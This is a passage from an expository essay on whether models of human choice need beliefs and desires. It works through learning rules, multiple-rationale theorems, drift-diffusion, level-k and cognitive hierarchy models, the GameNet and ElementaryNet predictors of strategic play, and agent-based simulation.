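The belief learner's attractions are equal to expected utilities, even though no probability appears in the rule. Suppose that this player began by thinking left and right equally likely, with as much confidence as one earlier round would justify. Both actions then had an expected utility of 3. After one left, the player's probability for left is 1.5 / 2, or 75%. The expected utility of A is now 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5, and that of B is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4, as in the table. The attractions of the player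 in between can't be expected utilities, because 2.5 for A would require a 75% probability of left, while 2.75 for B would require about 44%. This player's model still includes the payoffs, but nothing in it corresponds to a belief about the other player.

Real players seem to belong in this middle region. When Camerer and Ho fitted the rule to three sets of experimental data, their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5. They generally rejected both pure forms in favour of the mixed rule, although belief learning predicted better in some games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. But a δ of 0.5 doesn't prove that people lack beliefs. It might describe a group of both belief learners and reinforcement learners. Or players may pay less attention to what they would have earned from an action they didn't take, as Xie (2019) points out in *Monetary Payoff and Utility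 Function in Adaptive Learning Models*.

The rules are also hard to tell apart using data. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, simulated players with known learning rules and found that all four statistical methods tested had difficulty identifying those rules. James and Reagle (2013), in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, looked for the reason by simulating bidders who followed Camerer and Ho's rule for 50 rounds. In one task, bidders named a price for an item, and a randomly drawn price then determined whether they traded. James and Reagle compared a standard belief learner with reinforcement learners at six settings of the parameter that controls how attractions grow. At five of the settings, a statistical test could not distinguish their bids. In a sealed-bid auction, the test failed at four of the six. Players with identical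 parameters also often bid very differently because they had different luck.

Larger experiments help, but a mistake about what players want can still produce a mistake about whether they have beliefs. Xie simulated 1,000 players over 50 rounds of a game in which they could take a safe $4 or try for a riskier $9. Xie set the weight on missed payoffs at 0.5 when they were worse than the actual payoff and 0.8 when they were better. When Xie estimated the players' utilities along with the weights, the estimated weights averaged 0.51 and 0.79. When Xie instead assumed that people value money in direct proportion to its amount, the estimates were 1.76 and 0.52.

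As beliefs drop out, the meaning of "utility" changes too. In decision theory, the zero point is arbitrary, so subtracting 3 from every payoff should not change a player's choices. Xie proved that this holds for belief learning but not for reinforcement. In the example, the payoff from A falls from 2 to −1, and the payoff the player missed by not choosing B falls from 5 to 2. The belief learner still chooses B next time with a probability of 82%. The reinforcement learner's attraction to A is now 2 instead of 5, and the chance of repeating A drops from 88% to 27%. Zero separates success from failure for the reinforcement learner, though not for a pure belief learner, so a payoff above zero strengthens a habit and a payoff below zero weakens it. When Xie fitted the model to large laboratory experiments, players appeared to treat a payoff of zero as a failure.

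A direct test would be to announce before the next round that B now pays 100 if the other player goes left. Someone who thinks left has a 75% probability can immediately work out that B is worth at least 75. A reinforcement learner will not respond until it happens to try B by mistake. Even a belief learner can use the announcement only if its model is written with probabilities, because a list of attractions has no place to enter it. Two models that imply the same choices in every ordinary round can therefore differ in whether they contain beliefs.

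A single person may also switch between these ways of learning. In *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon ran an experiment designed to get around the difficulty of telling decision rules apart, and found evidence that people change their rule over time. *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* (2007) models players who begin much like belief learners and become more like reinforcement learners as play settles down and they learn to ignore inferior alternatives. The model predicted behaviour in new games as well as the original experience weighted attraction rule did, with fewer parameters. If it is right, a model with beliefs might suit someone's first few rounds better than the later ones.

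### Too many motives

Adding desires to a model can also make it unclear what a person wants. On Monday, the office kitchen had biscuits, apples and crisps, and Mina took a biscuit. On Tuesday, the apples had gone, and she took crisps. Limited attention was one explanation, but perhaps she has two motives, and a liking for sweet things guided her choice on Monday and a liking for salty things on Tuesday.

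Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, worked out how many motives are needed to explain a person's choices. They represented each motive as a ranking of all the options. A set of rankings explains her choices if, for every menu, the option she took ranks highest on that menu in at least one ranking. With N options, N rankings can explain any choices. The modeller writes one ranking for each option, with that option at the top, and then explains each choice after the fact by the ranking that has the chosen option at the top.

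They proved that N − 1 rankings are always enough. The modeller picks an option that the person does not take when everything is on offer, which for Mina could be apples. For each of the other options, the modeller then writes a ranking with that option first and apples second:

- biscuits, apples, crisps
- crisps, apples, biscuits

If Mina takes biscuits or crisps from any menu, the ranking with that snack at the top explains her choice. If she takes apples, one of the other snacks must have been missing, because she doesn't take apples from the full kitchen. The ranking with the missing snack at the top puts apples second, so it explains that choice. There are 24 possible patterns of choice from menus of two or three of these snacks. A single ranking can explain only six of them, but for each of the 24 there is a pair of rankings that explains it.

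In this kitchen, a model that allows Mina two motives is consistent with any choice she makes. It can't predict what she will take on Wednesday because it has no rule for which motive will determine her choice, and the modeller can find out only by watching her. Although every part of the model is a preference, the model fails the test that the same desires should explain choices across situations.

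Finding that a few motives explain someone's choices is much more informative when there are more options. Kalai and colleagues showed that as the number of options, N, grows, almost all patterns of choice need N − 1 rankings to explain them. Their proof implies that with 20 snacks, fewer than one pattern in 500 can be explained with fewer than 19 rankings. If two rankings explained everything Mina chose from every possible selection of those snacks, it would be hard to dismiss this as an artefact of the method.

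The number of rankings is still a crude measure, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledged. In an example they took from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frogs' legs. Two rankings explain this, with a simple rule for when each applies. Sen had suggested that such choices might arise because a dish's presence on the menu gives the diner information about the other dishes. Frogs' legs may indicate that the kitchen can cook steak well. On that account, the diner has one desire, for a good dinner, and a belief about the kitchen that changes with the menu.

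In other cases, the method needs many rankings to account for behaviour that has a simple explanation. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake may want a large slice without looking greedy, but with 100 slices, explaining the guest's choice from every possible selection takes seven rankings. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale may be balancing two opposed considerations, but with 100 candidates the method needs more than 40 rankings. A modeller would reach the simpler explanation only by knowing about the situation, which the method is designed to leave out.

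*Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* combines several utility functions to produce each choice, rather than using one at a time. Under one additional assumption, a person's choices generically require at most five "reasons" for each "mistake". This limits the number of reasons, but a modeller who adds them at anything like this rate is close to listing exceptions, and the description becomes no shorter than a record of what the person did.

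### From evidence to logit choice

Adding a mechanism to a model, by contrast, can leave its description of desires intact. In the drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. The model descends from a statistical procedure that Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. According to *The Drift Diffusion Model* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it is an optimal way to decide under reasonable assumptions, because it takes the least time on average for a given accuracy. In a version where the evidence moves in whole steps, we can derive how often each option is chosen.

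Mina's running total starts at 0. At each step, the latest evidence favours the cupboard with probability p, which raises the total by 1, or the apple with probability q = 1 − p, which lowers it by 1. She goes to the cupboard if the total reaches +n and takes the apple if it reaches −n.

Let n be 3, and consider the sequence up, up, down, up, up. It ends at +3 and has a probability of p⁴q. Its mirror image, down, down, up, down, down, ends at −3 and has a probability of q⁴p, so the first sequence is (p/q)³ times as probable as the second. Every sequence that ends at +3 has exactly three more ups than downs, so this ratio is the same for every pair of mirror images. Adding up all the pairs gives, for any threshold,

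P(cupboard) / P(apple) = (p/q)ⁿ

Since the total always reaches one threshold or the other in the end, the two probabilities add up to 1, and

P(cupboard) = 1 / [1 + (q/p)ⁿ] = 1 / [1 + exp(−n ln(p/q))]

This is the logit rule, provided that ln(p/q), which measures how strongly each step leans towards the cupboard, is proportional to the difference in utility. In the full model, the steps shrink until the total moves continuously. If it drifts at a speed of d × [u(a) − u(b)], with noise of variance σ² per unit of time and thresholds at +B and −B, the result is

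P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2dB/σ²) [u(a) − u(b)]))

The precision is therefore 2dB/σ². A higher threshold or less noise makes Mina more consistent, and neither changes what she wants.

The mechanism also helps distinguish a strong preference in a careless person from a weak preference in a careful one, which the logit rule cannot do.

| Chance that a step favours the cupboard | Threshold | Chance of going to the cupboard | Average number of steps |
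|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 77% | 8 |
| 60% | 6 | 92% | 25 |
| 77% | 1 | 77% | 1 |

The people in the first and last rows make the same choices equally often, but the one with the weaker preference takes about eight times as long, so their response times distinguish them. *Testing the Drift Diffusion Model* proves that choices and response times together uniquely determine the model's parameters, and provides a statistical test of whether data fit the model. In this case, adding mechanistic detail gives the modeller better evidence about desire.

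Desire stays in the model because the utilities determine the drift. With utilities, a drift of 1 for biscuits over apples and 1 for apples over crisps implies a drift of 2 for biscuits over crisps. If a modeller instead estimated a separate drift for every pair of snacks, the drifts need not add up like this, and the last could even be −1. No utilities could then produce all three drifts, and the model would describe three separate choices without describing how much the person wants each snack.

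Beliefs drop out of a model more easily than desires do. A modeller who based the drift only on the cupboard's overall utility of 8 would have to estimate it again after Mina heard that the packet was empty, but one who had kept the probability separate could calculate the new drift.

### Wanting without a part that wants

In discussing the thermostat essay with readers, Steiner also suggested that a model might have recognisable psychological parts but spread wanting across several of them, which conflict or reinforce each other depending on the context. The model could reproduce what people say about their wants even though no single part represented a want. It would be far simpler than a physical model, so physics is not the only alternative to beliefs and desires.

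Mina's trip to the kitchen might involve a habit of getting up at four, a pull towards any snack she can see, and a restraint that operates when she remembers her diet. The habit operates whether or not she is hungry, the pull ends when someone closes the packet, and the restraint makes her eat less without favouring any food. None of these is a desire for a biscuit. Yet on most afternoons, together they lead her to eat one, and if a colleague asks why, she says she wanted it.

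A model can be split into parts and still describe desires if the effects of the parts add up, as separate terms for taste and health can. If ten yes-or-no circumstances each add or subtract a fixed amount, 11 numbers (a baseline and one for each circumstance) are enough to specify how strongly Mina is inclined towards biscuits in every situation. If the effect of each circumstance instead depends on all the others, the model could need a separate number for each of the 1,024 combinations. A modeller could still call these numbers utilities, but they would only record how Mina behaves in each situation.

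Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain contains a single quantity of the kind economists describe. Researchers have found many neurons whose activity rises and falls with how much someone values an option, and have often inferred that these neurons represent value. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv consider the possibility that neither this region nor any other part of the brain represents value. The correlation alone doesn't rule this out, because a neuron that tracked what Mina was attending to would also respond more to food she liked. If value is not represented in the brain, a more faithful model of hers would have no variable for a modeller to label "utility".

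That would not show that Mina never wants a biscuit. Bennett recommended treating whether statements like "she wants a biscuit" are true as a separate question from whether desires exist. The statements could be true even if the noun "desire" misled people into looking for an object. Mina meets his unity condition if she gets hold of biscuits in varied ways that have nothing in common except that they get her biscuits, however many parts produce that pattern. If she eats biscuits only when an open packet is in front of her, mentioning a desire adds little to the explanation of her behavior.

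Describing the whole also saves calculation, as it did with the chess player in the Game of Life. One reader pointed out to Steiner that anybody can predict that Garry Kasparov would beat a random opponent, even if they can't predict his moves. A modeller who had only a description of Kasparov's interacting habits and impulses would have to simulate whole games to reach the same conclusion.

A modeller has to run a model of this sort in many situations to find out what the person wants, and see which beliefs and desires best describe what the model does. The answer may depend on which situations the modeller tries. If an open packet of biscuits is always in view, the trials can't distinguish a desire for biscuits from a reaction to seeing them, so some trials should have the packet shut in a cupboard.

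## How much detail do experiments on strategic play support?

One way to test whether a model of a person needs beliefs is to change only what the person has reason to believe. This is easy in a game that two people play only once. In a matrix game, experimenters show both players a table of payoffs and the players choose at the same time. Neither learns the result before moving on to a new game and a new opponent, so they can't learn from experience as the players in Camerer and Ho's experiments could. A belief about the opponent is a probability for each action the opponent might take. The main evidence for that belief is the opponent's payoffs, which the experimenter can change.

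### Steps of reasoning

Suppose Mina can choose Top or Bottom, while a stranger chooses Left or Right. Top gives her a utility of 4 if the stranger chooses Left and 0 if the stranger chooses Right. Bottom gives her 3 either way. If she thinks the stranger will choose Left with probability p, Top has an expected utility of 4p, so she should choose it only if p is above 75%.

In version A of the game, the stranger gets 5 for going left and 1 for going right, whatever Mina does. Version B swaps these two payoffs. Mina's payoffs are the same in both versions. If she predicts what the stranger will do and responds to it, she will choose Top in version A and Bottom in version B. If she goes for the largest payoff she could get, a rule called maxmax, she will choose Top in both.

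The classical prediction for such games is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best response to the other's. People facing a new game often depart from it, and behavioural game theorists have developed models in which players reason only a few steps ahead. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) describe the main ones in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*.

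In the level-k model, a level-0 player does not respond to any belief about the opponent, and in most versions of the model picks an action at random. A level-1 player plays the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on. At level 1, Mina thinks Left is 50% likely, so Top is worth 2 to her on average and she chooses Bottom in both versions of the game. At level 2, she expects the stranger to prefer 5 to 1, so she predicts Left and chooses Top in version A, and predicts Right and chooses Bottom in version B.

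The cognitive hierarchy model lets players allow for opponents at several levels. A level-2 player thinks the opponent may be at level 0 or level 1, and weights these possibilities by how common each level really is. Modellers usually assume that levels follow a Poisson distribution with an average of τ, which makes level-1 players τ times as common as level-0 players. If τ is 2, Mina at level 2 thinks there is a one-third chance that the stranger is choosing at random. In version A, her probability for Left is

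⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 100% = 83%

and she chooses Top. If τ is 0.5, the chance of a random opponent rises to two-thirds and her probability for Left falls to 67%, so she chooses Bottom. Her choice is then the same as a level-1 player's, although she has thought about the stranger's payoffs.

Quantal cognitive hierarchy replaces each best response with a logit choice based on each action's expected utility against the mix of lower levels. The model's prediction averages the predictions for each level, weighted by how common that level is.

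The table gives the predictions for Mina's game, with τ at 2 and, in the last row, a precision of 1.

| Model of Mina | Chance of Top in version A | Chance of Top in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, choosing at random | 50% | 50% |
| Maxmax | 100% | 100% |
| Level 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Level 2 in the level-k model | 100% | 0% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, all levels | 66% | 7% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, all levels | 50% | 19% |

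### How much of the pattern a model captures

People who face the same game choose differently, so no model that uses only the payoffs can predict every choice. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed comparing a model's error with the lowest error that anyone could achieve from the same information:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

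A model's completeness is 0 if it predicts no better than a naive baseline, such as random choice, and 1 if it captures all the predictable variation, which means its error is the lowest achievable. Researchers estimate that lowest error by looking up what other people did in exactly the same situation and predicting that.

They first applied this to 8,906 valuations of lotteries. Predicting that people would value each lottery at its average payoff gave an error of 103.81. Prospect theory reduced the error to 67.38, and predicting each lottery's average valuation reduced it to 65.58. Prospect theory's completeness is therefore (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95%. Almost all its remaining error comes from disagreement among people who valued the same lottery. Expected utility had an error of 99.67 and a completeness of 11%.

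For games, Fudenberg and colleagues measured how often the cognitive hierarchy model correctly predicted the action a person took, using 23,137 choices in 486 games with three actions per player. Of these games, 86 came from earlier laboratory experiments, 200 had randomly generated payoffs, and 200 were designed by an algorithm so that the level-1 model would predict play badly. The cognitive hierarchy model's completeness was 68% in games where no action was clearly inferior to another, and 97% in games where the level-1 action had a large advantage against a random opponent. But the model always gave the highest probability to the level-1 action, so the higher levels contributed nothing to these scores.

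Predicting what share of people will take each action is a harder test. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang ran it on 466 of these games in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*. The plain cognitive hierarchy scored 0.436 for completeness. Logit level-1, in which players respond with error to a random opponent, scored 0.727. Logit cognitive hierarchy, another name for the quantal version, scored 0.729.

The plain model does badly partly because it has only one way to explain a poor choice. An action is strictly dominated if some other action pays more whatever the opponent does. In the plain model, only level-0 players choose such an action. An earlier draft of the paper, *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020), reports that the plain model fitted best with an average level of 0.5. This puts 61% of players at level 0, so the model predicts that about 20% of people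 will choose any given dominated action. The median share in the data was 3%. A higher average level would correct this, but the model would then predict too few choices of actions that are poor but not dominated.

With logit error included, the best-fitting average level was 1.4, which puts only 25% of players at level 0. A modeller who left out error would conclude that more than twice as many players had chosen without any belief about the opponent. Even someone more interested in beliefs than in prediction therefore has a strong reason to include the precision parameter.

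Moving further, from logit level-1 to logit cognitive hierarchy, improved completeness by only 0.002. Level-1 players ignore the opponent's payoffs, and Fudenberg and colleagues took the result as a sign that people's first attempts at many of these games are rather unstrategic.

### How much behaviour a model rules out

A model can also fit well because it would fit almost anything. To measure this, Fudenberg and colleagues generated random data, fitted the model to them as closely as possible, and calculated

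restrictiveness = model's average error on random data / baseline's average error on the same data

A restrictiveness of 1 means that the model fits random behaviour no better than the baseline does, and 0 means that it can fit any behaviour. Ideally, a model scores highly on both measures, which means that it fits what people do and could have fitted little else.

Each set of random data for the games gave the share of players choosing each action in each game. The shares were random except that at most a third of players could choose a dominated action, and at least a third had to choose an action that was better than all the others whatever the opponent did. All the models satisfy these two conditions, so restrictiveness measures what else the models rule out.

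| Model | Adjustable parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.436 | 0.992 |
| Logit level-1 | 1 | 0.727 | 0.970 |
| Logit cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 0.729 | 0.971 |

The 2020 draft instead put restrictiveness at 0.930 for logit level-1 and 0.822 for logit cognitive hierarchy, which suggested that the second parameter made the model noticeably less restrictive and hardly more accurate. The draft used 100 sets of random data, while the published figures come from 1,000 sets and a slightly different formula. The gap does not appear in the published figures. On these games, then, allowing for several levels of reasoning neither helps nor hurts by either measure. A modeller who needs Mina to respond to the stranger's payoffs can include the extra levels and lose almost nothing in restrictiveness or accuracy.

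Prospect theory contrasts sharply with these models. On 25 lotteries with two possible prizes, its completeness was 0.95 but its restrictiveness was only 0.28, although the version tested has just three parameters. It would have fitted most patterns of valuation in which people prefer better lotteries to worse ones. It rules out more patterns when lotteries are more complicated. Its restrictiveness was 0.57 on a set of three-prize lotteries and 0.83 on a set of six-prize lotteries. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how flexible a model is.

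Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, argues that these measures are unfair to a theory whose supporters already have a good idea of its parameters. Users of prospect theory don't expect people to give unlikely prizes too little weight, though the formula allows it. Einsiedler therefore drew parameters from values that earlier research supports instead of fitting them to the new data. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted. Disappointment aversion, a rival theory in which people especially dislike getting less than a lottery was worth to them, kept only 3%. With these values, prospect theory also ruled out about as much as its rival. Einsiedler tested lotteries, but the same method could work for games, since published estimates of precision and levels exist.

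### Better models of players without beliefs

Random choice is a crude description of someone who hasn't thought about the opponent, because such a player may still look at the payoffs. Besides maxmax, researchers have considered maxmin, which picks the action with the best worst case. Under maxmin, Mina would choose Bottom, which guarantees her at least 3. Other rules pick the action that could lead to the largest total payoff or the smallest gap between the players' payoffs.

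Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, tested whether such rules help a modeller work out what people want. They used games with three actions per player and random payoffs. They treated each payoff as coming from some units of a good plus a sum of money:

payoff = v × units + money

The players saw only the final payoffs. The models had to estimate v, the value of a unit, from the players' choices. Chui and colleagues knew v, so they could check each estimate against the true value, which is rarely possible outside an experiment.

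The model that best predicted choices and estimated v was a quantal cognitive hierarchy whose level-0 players mixed four such rules with some random choice. Nash equilibrium was the worst at both. Most of the improvement came from the description of level-0 players, and the choice of model for strategic players mattered less.

A player's choices reveal nothing about what they value if they pick at random, but reveal something if they go for the largest possible payoff, even without thinking about the opponent. So in this case, adding detail about players who form no beliefs about their opponent led to better estimates of desires.

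But a modeller who keeps making level-0 behaviour more elaborate may accidentally build strategic reasoning into it. The model would still divide players into those who respond to beliefs and those who don't, but the division would no longer mean anything.

### Where strategic behaviour begins

Checking that the description of level-0 players never mentions a belief is not enough because, as Wright and Leyton-Brown point out, the same behaviour may have another description that does. For example, Mina could follow the rule "choose Top if the stranger's payoffs are higher on the left, and otherwise choose Bottom". The rule mentions no belief, but in both versions of the game it leads her to the same choices as predicting the stranger's action and responding to it.

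They therefore looked for a definition based on how a model behaves across all possible games. In 2020 they counted a model as strategic if it sometimes responds to changes in the opponent's payoffs alone and also reliably favours actions that are much better for the player. They later revised this, and D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, restate the definitions of 2022:

- An action is ζ-dominant if it pays more than every alternative by a margin greater than ζ, whatever the opponent does.
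- A model of a player is dominance-responsive if there is some positive ζ for which it makes a ζ-dominant action the most likely choice in every game that has one.
- A model is weakly non-strategic if it can't be represented as a logit best response to any dominance-responsive model of the opponent.

Under the last definition, Mina's behaviour is strategic if it could be a logit response to a minimally sensible prediction of what the stranger will do. A prediction is minimally sensible if it assigns a high probability to any action that is far better for the stranger than every other action.

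Wright and Leyton-Brown also identified a large family of models that can never be strategic, which they called elementary models. An elementary model first combines the two players' payoffs for each outcome into a single score, then applies a rule of any complexity to the table of scores.

The score must also lose information. Either it depends on only one player's payoffs, as in maxmax, or it is "non-encoding", which means that, for each player, there is no limit to how much that player's payoff can differ between outcomes with the same score. Adding the payoffs meets this condition, because a total of 9 could come from 4 and 5 or from −91 and 100. The condition rules out, for example, a score that interleaves the digits of the two payoffs, because the second stage could recover both payoffs from it.

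They proved that every elementary model, and every weighted average of elementary models, is weakly non-strategic. To respond strategically, Mina needs both the stranger's payoffs, to predict what the stranger will do, and her own, to decide how to respond. An elementary model loses too much information about one or the other. Such a model, or an average of several, therefore either ignores the opponent's payoffs completely or chooses dominated actions at some minimum rate, however large the resulting loss.

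Mina's game shows why both halves of that result matter. A version of Mina who looks only for the largest total payoff sees these scores:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top, version A | 9 | 1 |
| Bottom, version A | 8 | 4 |
| Top, version B | 5 | 5 |
| Bottom, version B | 4 | 8 |

She chooses Top in version A, for the total of 9, and Bottom in version B, for the total of 8. She switches when only the stranger's payoffs change, as a strategic player does, but she does it without predicting anything. Another game can distinguish the two kinds of player. Suppose Top pays her 4 and Bottom pays her 3 whatever the stranger does, and choosing Bottom also gives the stranger an extra 10. A strategic player who wants a high payoff chooses Top, while one who looks for the largest total chooses Bottom.

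This test assumes that Mina cares only about her own payoffs in the table. If she also cares about the stranger's winnings, she might choose Bottom after predicting what the stranger will do, and her behaviour would still count as non-strategic under the definition. To avoid this, a modeller would have to replace the sums of money in the table with her utilities, which the experiment does not supply.

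The definition also classifies level-1 players as nonstrategic, because logit level-1 needs only the player's own payoffs and is therefore an elementary model. Economists usually call these players strategic, because they respond to a belief that the opponent will choose at random. But Mina at level 1 would still think Left was 50% likely if the stranger stood to gain a million by going left. A belief that no evidence about the opponent can change does little of what beliefs are supposed to do. So a model can reach a completeness of 0.727 without describing anyone as responding to what the opponent wants.

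### GameNet and ElementaryNet

Jason Hartford, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown introduced GameNet in 2016. It is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that it learns from data, and it became one of the best predictors of how people play new games. Its feature layers turn the payoffs into a prediction of level-0 behaviour, and its action response layers add players who respond to that prediction, much as in a quantal cognitive hierarchy. GameNet learns both sets of layers together, so its users do not need to decide in advance what level-0 players do.

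D'Eon and colleagues proved that the level-0 part can itself reason strategically. They did so by choosing numbers for the network that make it give a logit best response to an opponent who follows maxmax. In version A of Mina's game, the calculation goes like this:

1. For each of the stranger's actions, the network finds the stranger's highest possible payoff, which is 5 for Left and 1 for Right.
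2. It compares these with the highest payoff overall, marking Left with a 1 and Right with a 0.
3. It adds a large number to Mina's payoffs in the marked column and subtracts another from all her payoffs. Anything that comes out negative becomes zero. If the numbers are 10 and 5, the Left column becomes 9 for Top and 8 for Bottom, and the Right column becomes zero.
4. It applies the logit formula to what remains. The difference between 9 and 8 gives Top a probability of 73%.

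In version B, the network marks Right instead. Top then scores 5 and Bottom 8, and the probability of Top falls to 5%. Someone with a precision of 1 who is certain what the stranger will do would choose with the same probabilities. The pattern of ones and zeros functions as a belief, although it is in the part of the model that is supposed to describe players without beliefs.

The proof shows what GameNet can do, though a fitted version might not do it. Even so, a modeller can't take the share of players GameNet assigns to level 0 as the share who respond to no belief, because the model could put some or all of the strategic reasoning in either part and make similar predictions.

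D'Eon and colleagues built ElementaryNet to restore the division. ElementaryNet first reduces the two payoffs for each outcome to a single score. One version uses four such scores: the player's own payoff, the opponent's payoff, their sum and their difference. It processes each score in a separate channel and takes a weighted average of the resulting predictions, so it can't combine the scores to recover both payoffs. A second version learns its own weights for adding the payoffs. Both versions are averages of elementary models, so they are provably non-strategic, however complicated the later layers are.

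To test how the restriction affects predictions, D'Eon and colleagues collected 26,553 choices in 366 games from 12 experimental studies. They trained each network on 80% of the games, chose its settings using another 10%, and tested it on the rest. The results depended heavily on which games were in the test set, so they repeated the procedure 250 times with different random splits. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of players taking each action.

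| Model | Without explicit best-responders | With one level of best-responders |
|---|---|---|
| GameNet | About as accurate as a five-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy | Much more accurate |
| ElementaryNet | Less accurate than a two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy | As accurate as GameNet |

The two entries for ElementaryNet are the most informative. Without best-responders, it did very badly, despite having far more adjustable numbers than the simple model that beat it. It matched GameNet once D'Eon and colleagues added a single level of players who respond to its predictions. This is probably because many people in these experiments do respond to what the opponent is likely to do. Overfitting, in which a flexible model learns accidents of its training data, is an unlikely explanation for the bad result, because adding the best-responders made the model more flexible and its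 predictions more accurate.

GameNet's level-0 part performed fairly well without any explicit best-responders, which fits the proof that it can compute best responses itself. If D'Eon and colleagues had tested only GameNet, they could have concluded that people's play is mostly non-strategic but complicated.

The level-1 player in Mina's game ignored the stranger's payoffs, but one level is enough here because these level-0 players don't choose at random. If Mina thinks the stranger follows maxmax, she expects Left in version A and Right in version B, so a single step of reasoning leads her to switch.

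The restriction therefore did not reduce accuracy, and it made the distinction between the two kinds of player meaningful again. The four fixed scores also did about as well as the learned ones, so the model did not need new ways of combining the payoffs. However, a modeller still knows only that its later layers describe behaviour without strategic reasoning, not what that behaviour is. D'Eon and colleagues also found that two or three levels of best-responders made ElementaryNet substantially worse, possibly because of overfitting, and said this needed more study.

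These results are hard to reconcile with the success of logit level-1, which is also an elementary model. Fudenberg and colleagues found that it performed almost as well as the full logit cognitive hierarchy, whereas ElementaryNet on its own did worse than a model of that kind. The two teams used partly different sets of games and different measures of error, which may explain the conflict. Until somebody compares the models on the same games, it is safer to conclude that some play is strategic than to estimate how much.

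### Noise that depends on the game

GameNet and ElementaryNet use neural networks to describe level-0 players. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) instead used neural networks to adjust the strategic part of a model. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Each person played 20 games, with a new opponent each time and no feedback until the end.

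They measured completeness against a neural network that predicted choices directly from payoffs, with no beliefs or utilities built in. Nash equilibrium reached 22% completeness, while a level-1 model with logit error and risk aversion reached 82%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Fudenberg and colleagues, who used different games and a different standard for the best achievable prediction.

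The behavioural models so far used the same precision for every game. Zhu and colleagues let a neural network set the precision from the payoffs, so people could make more errors in some games than in others. They did the same for the precision that players expect of their opponents, which determines how confident each player is about what the opponent will do. With everyone at level 2, this model reached a completeness of 96%. Letting the mixture of levels vary between games as well raised completeness only to 97%.

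This adds detail in a different way from GameNet. The network can change how accurately people respond and how much error they expect from others, but the model around it still includes a belief about the opponent and a utility for each payoff. If the stranger's payoffs change, a modeller can see how Mina's belief changes and how that affects her expected utility from playing Top.

The added freedom is considerable, though. In version A of Mina's game, changing the precision she expects of the stranger can move her probability for Left anywhere from 50% to nearly 100%. Ignoring risk aversion, the expected utility of Top then ranges from 2 to almost 4, while Bottom is always worth 3, so either action could be better. Changing her own precision can then move the probability that she chooses the better action anywhere from 50% to almost 100%. The two parameters can therefore reproduce practically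 any share of people choosing Top in this one game. The model is limited because the networks have to calculate both parameters from the payoffs by a rule that also works for other games.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for evidence that precision measures a real difficulty in the game. They identified the features of games that went with low precision and combined them into an index of complexity. The features included how many steps of reasoning it takes to find the equilibrium, how hard it is to weigh one action's payoffs against another's, and how unequal the players' payoffs are.

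In a second experiment, 1,008 new participants played 500 new games and reported how certain they were that each choice was their best one. In games with a higher index, people's choices depended less on the difference in expected utility, as the model implies. People also took longer over these games (a correlation of 0.23) and were less certain of their choices (0.24). These correlations are weak, but they come from evidence other than the choices. They support attributing at least part of the variation in precision to the difficulty of working out the best response. A modeller can add this difficulty without changing what the players want.

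## What do simulated people gain and lose when they are made more realistic?

The players in these experiments saw little more than a table of payoffs. The artificial people in social simulations have to do much more. In an agent-based model, a computer tracks many individuals, called agents, who might choose where to live, copy their neighbours or run from a fire, and the modeller observes how the whole group behaves. Researchers have argued for decades about how much psychology each agent needs.

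### Simple agents and descriptive agents

In 1997 Robert Axelrod defended the rule "Keep It Simple, Stupid" (KISS). According to *BDI agents in social simulations* (Adam and Gaudou, 2016), his reason was that researchers and their readers can only understand so much, and when a simulation produces a surprising result, they need to be sure they know everything that went into it.

In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, agents want only not to be in a minority among their neighbours, and they move if they are. The neighbourhoods end up segregated, although no agent wanted that. Since this mild desire is the only one the agents have, it must be responsible. If they also had jobs, children and favourite shops, a modeller would struggle to tell which of these had separated them. Some simple agents have no desires at all. Dirk Helbing and colleagues modelled a panicking crowd as particles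 in a force field to find out where the pressure becomes dangerous.

Edmonds and Moss (2005), in *From KISS to KIDS*, proposed the opposite approach, with the slogan "Keep it Descriptive Stupid". The modeller starts with the most straightforward description of the subject, using all the available evidence, including anecdotes and expert opinion, and simplifies only when the model and the evidence justify it. Their example was a simulation of how households influence each other's water use.

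Modellers can check descriptive agents in more ways than simple ones. *Sociology and simulation* points out that modellers can compare such agents with people's own accounts of what they do, and the simulated totals with real statistics. Schelling's agents have too little detail for people to recognise themselves in them. But a descriptive model can become too complicated for its makers to understand. In *The inevitable "layering" of models to extend the reach of our understanding*, Edmonds (2023) questioned the norm that modellers should completely understand their models, since some phenomena may have no adequate model that is simple enough. He proposed layering models, so that one helps people understand another.

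Jager (2017), in *Enhancing the Realism of Simulation (EROS)*, argued for using psychological theories wherever they exist. A little psychology need not make a model complicated. In one simulation of how new products spread, the utility of a product to an agent is

U = β × (how well it suits the agent) + (1 − β) × (share of neighbours who have it)

One parameter, β, is enough to separate agents who follow their own tastes from those who follow the crowd.

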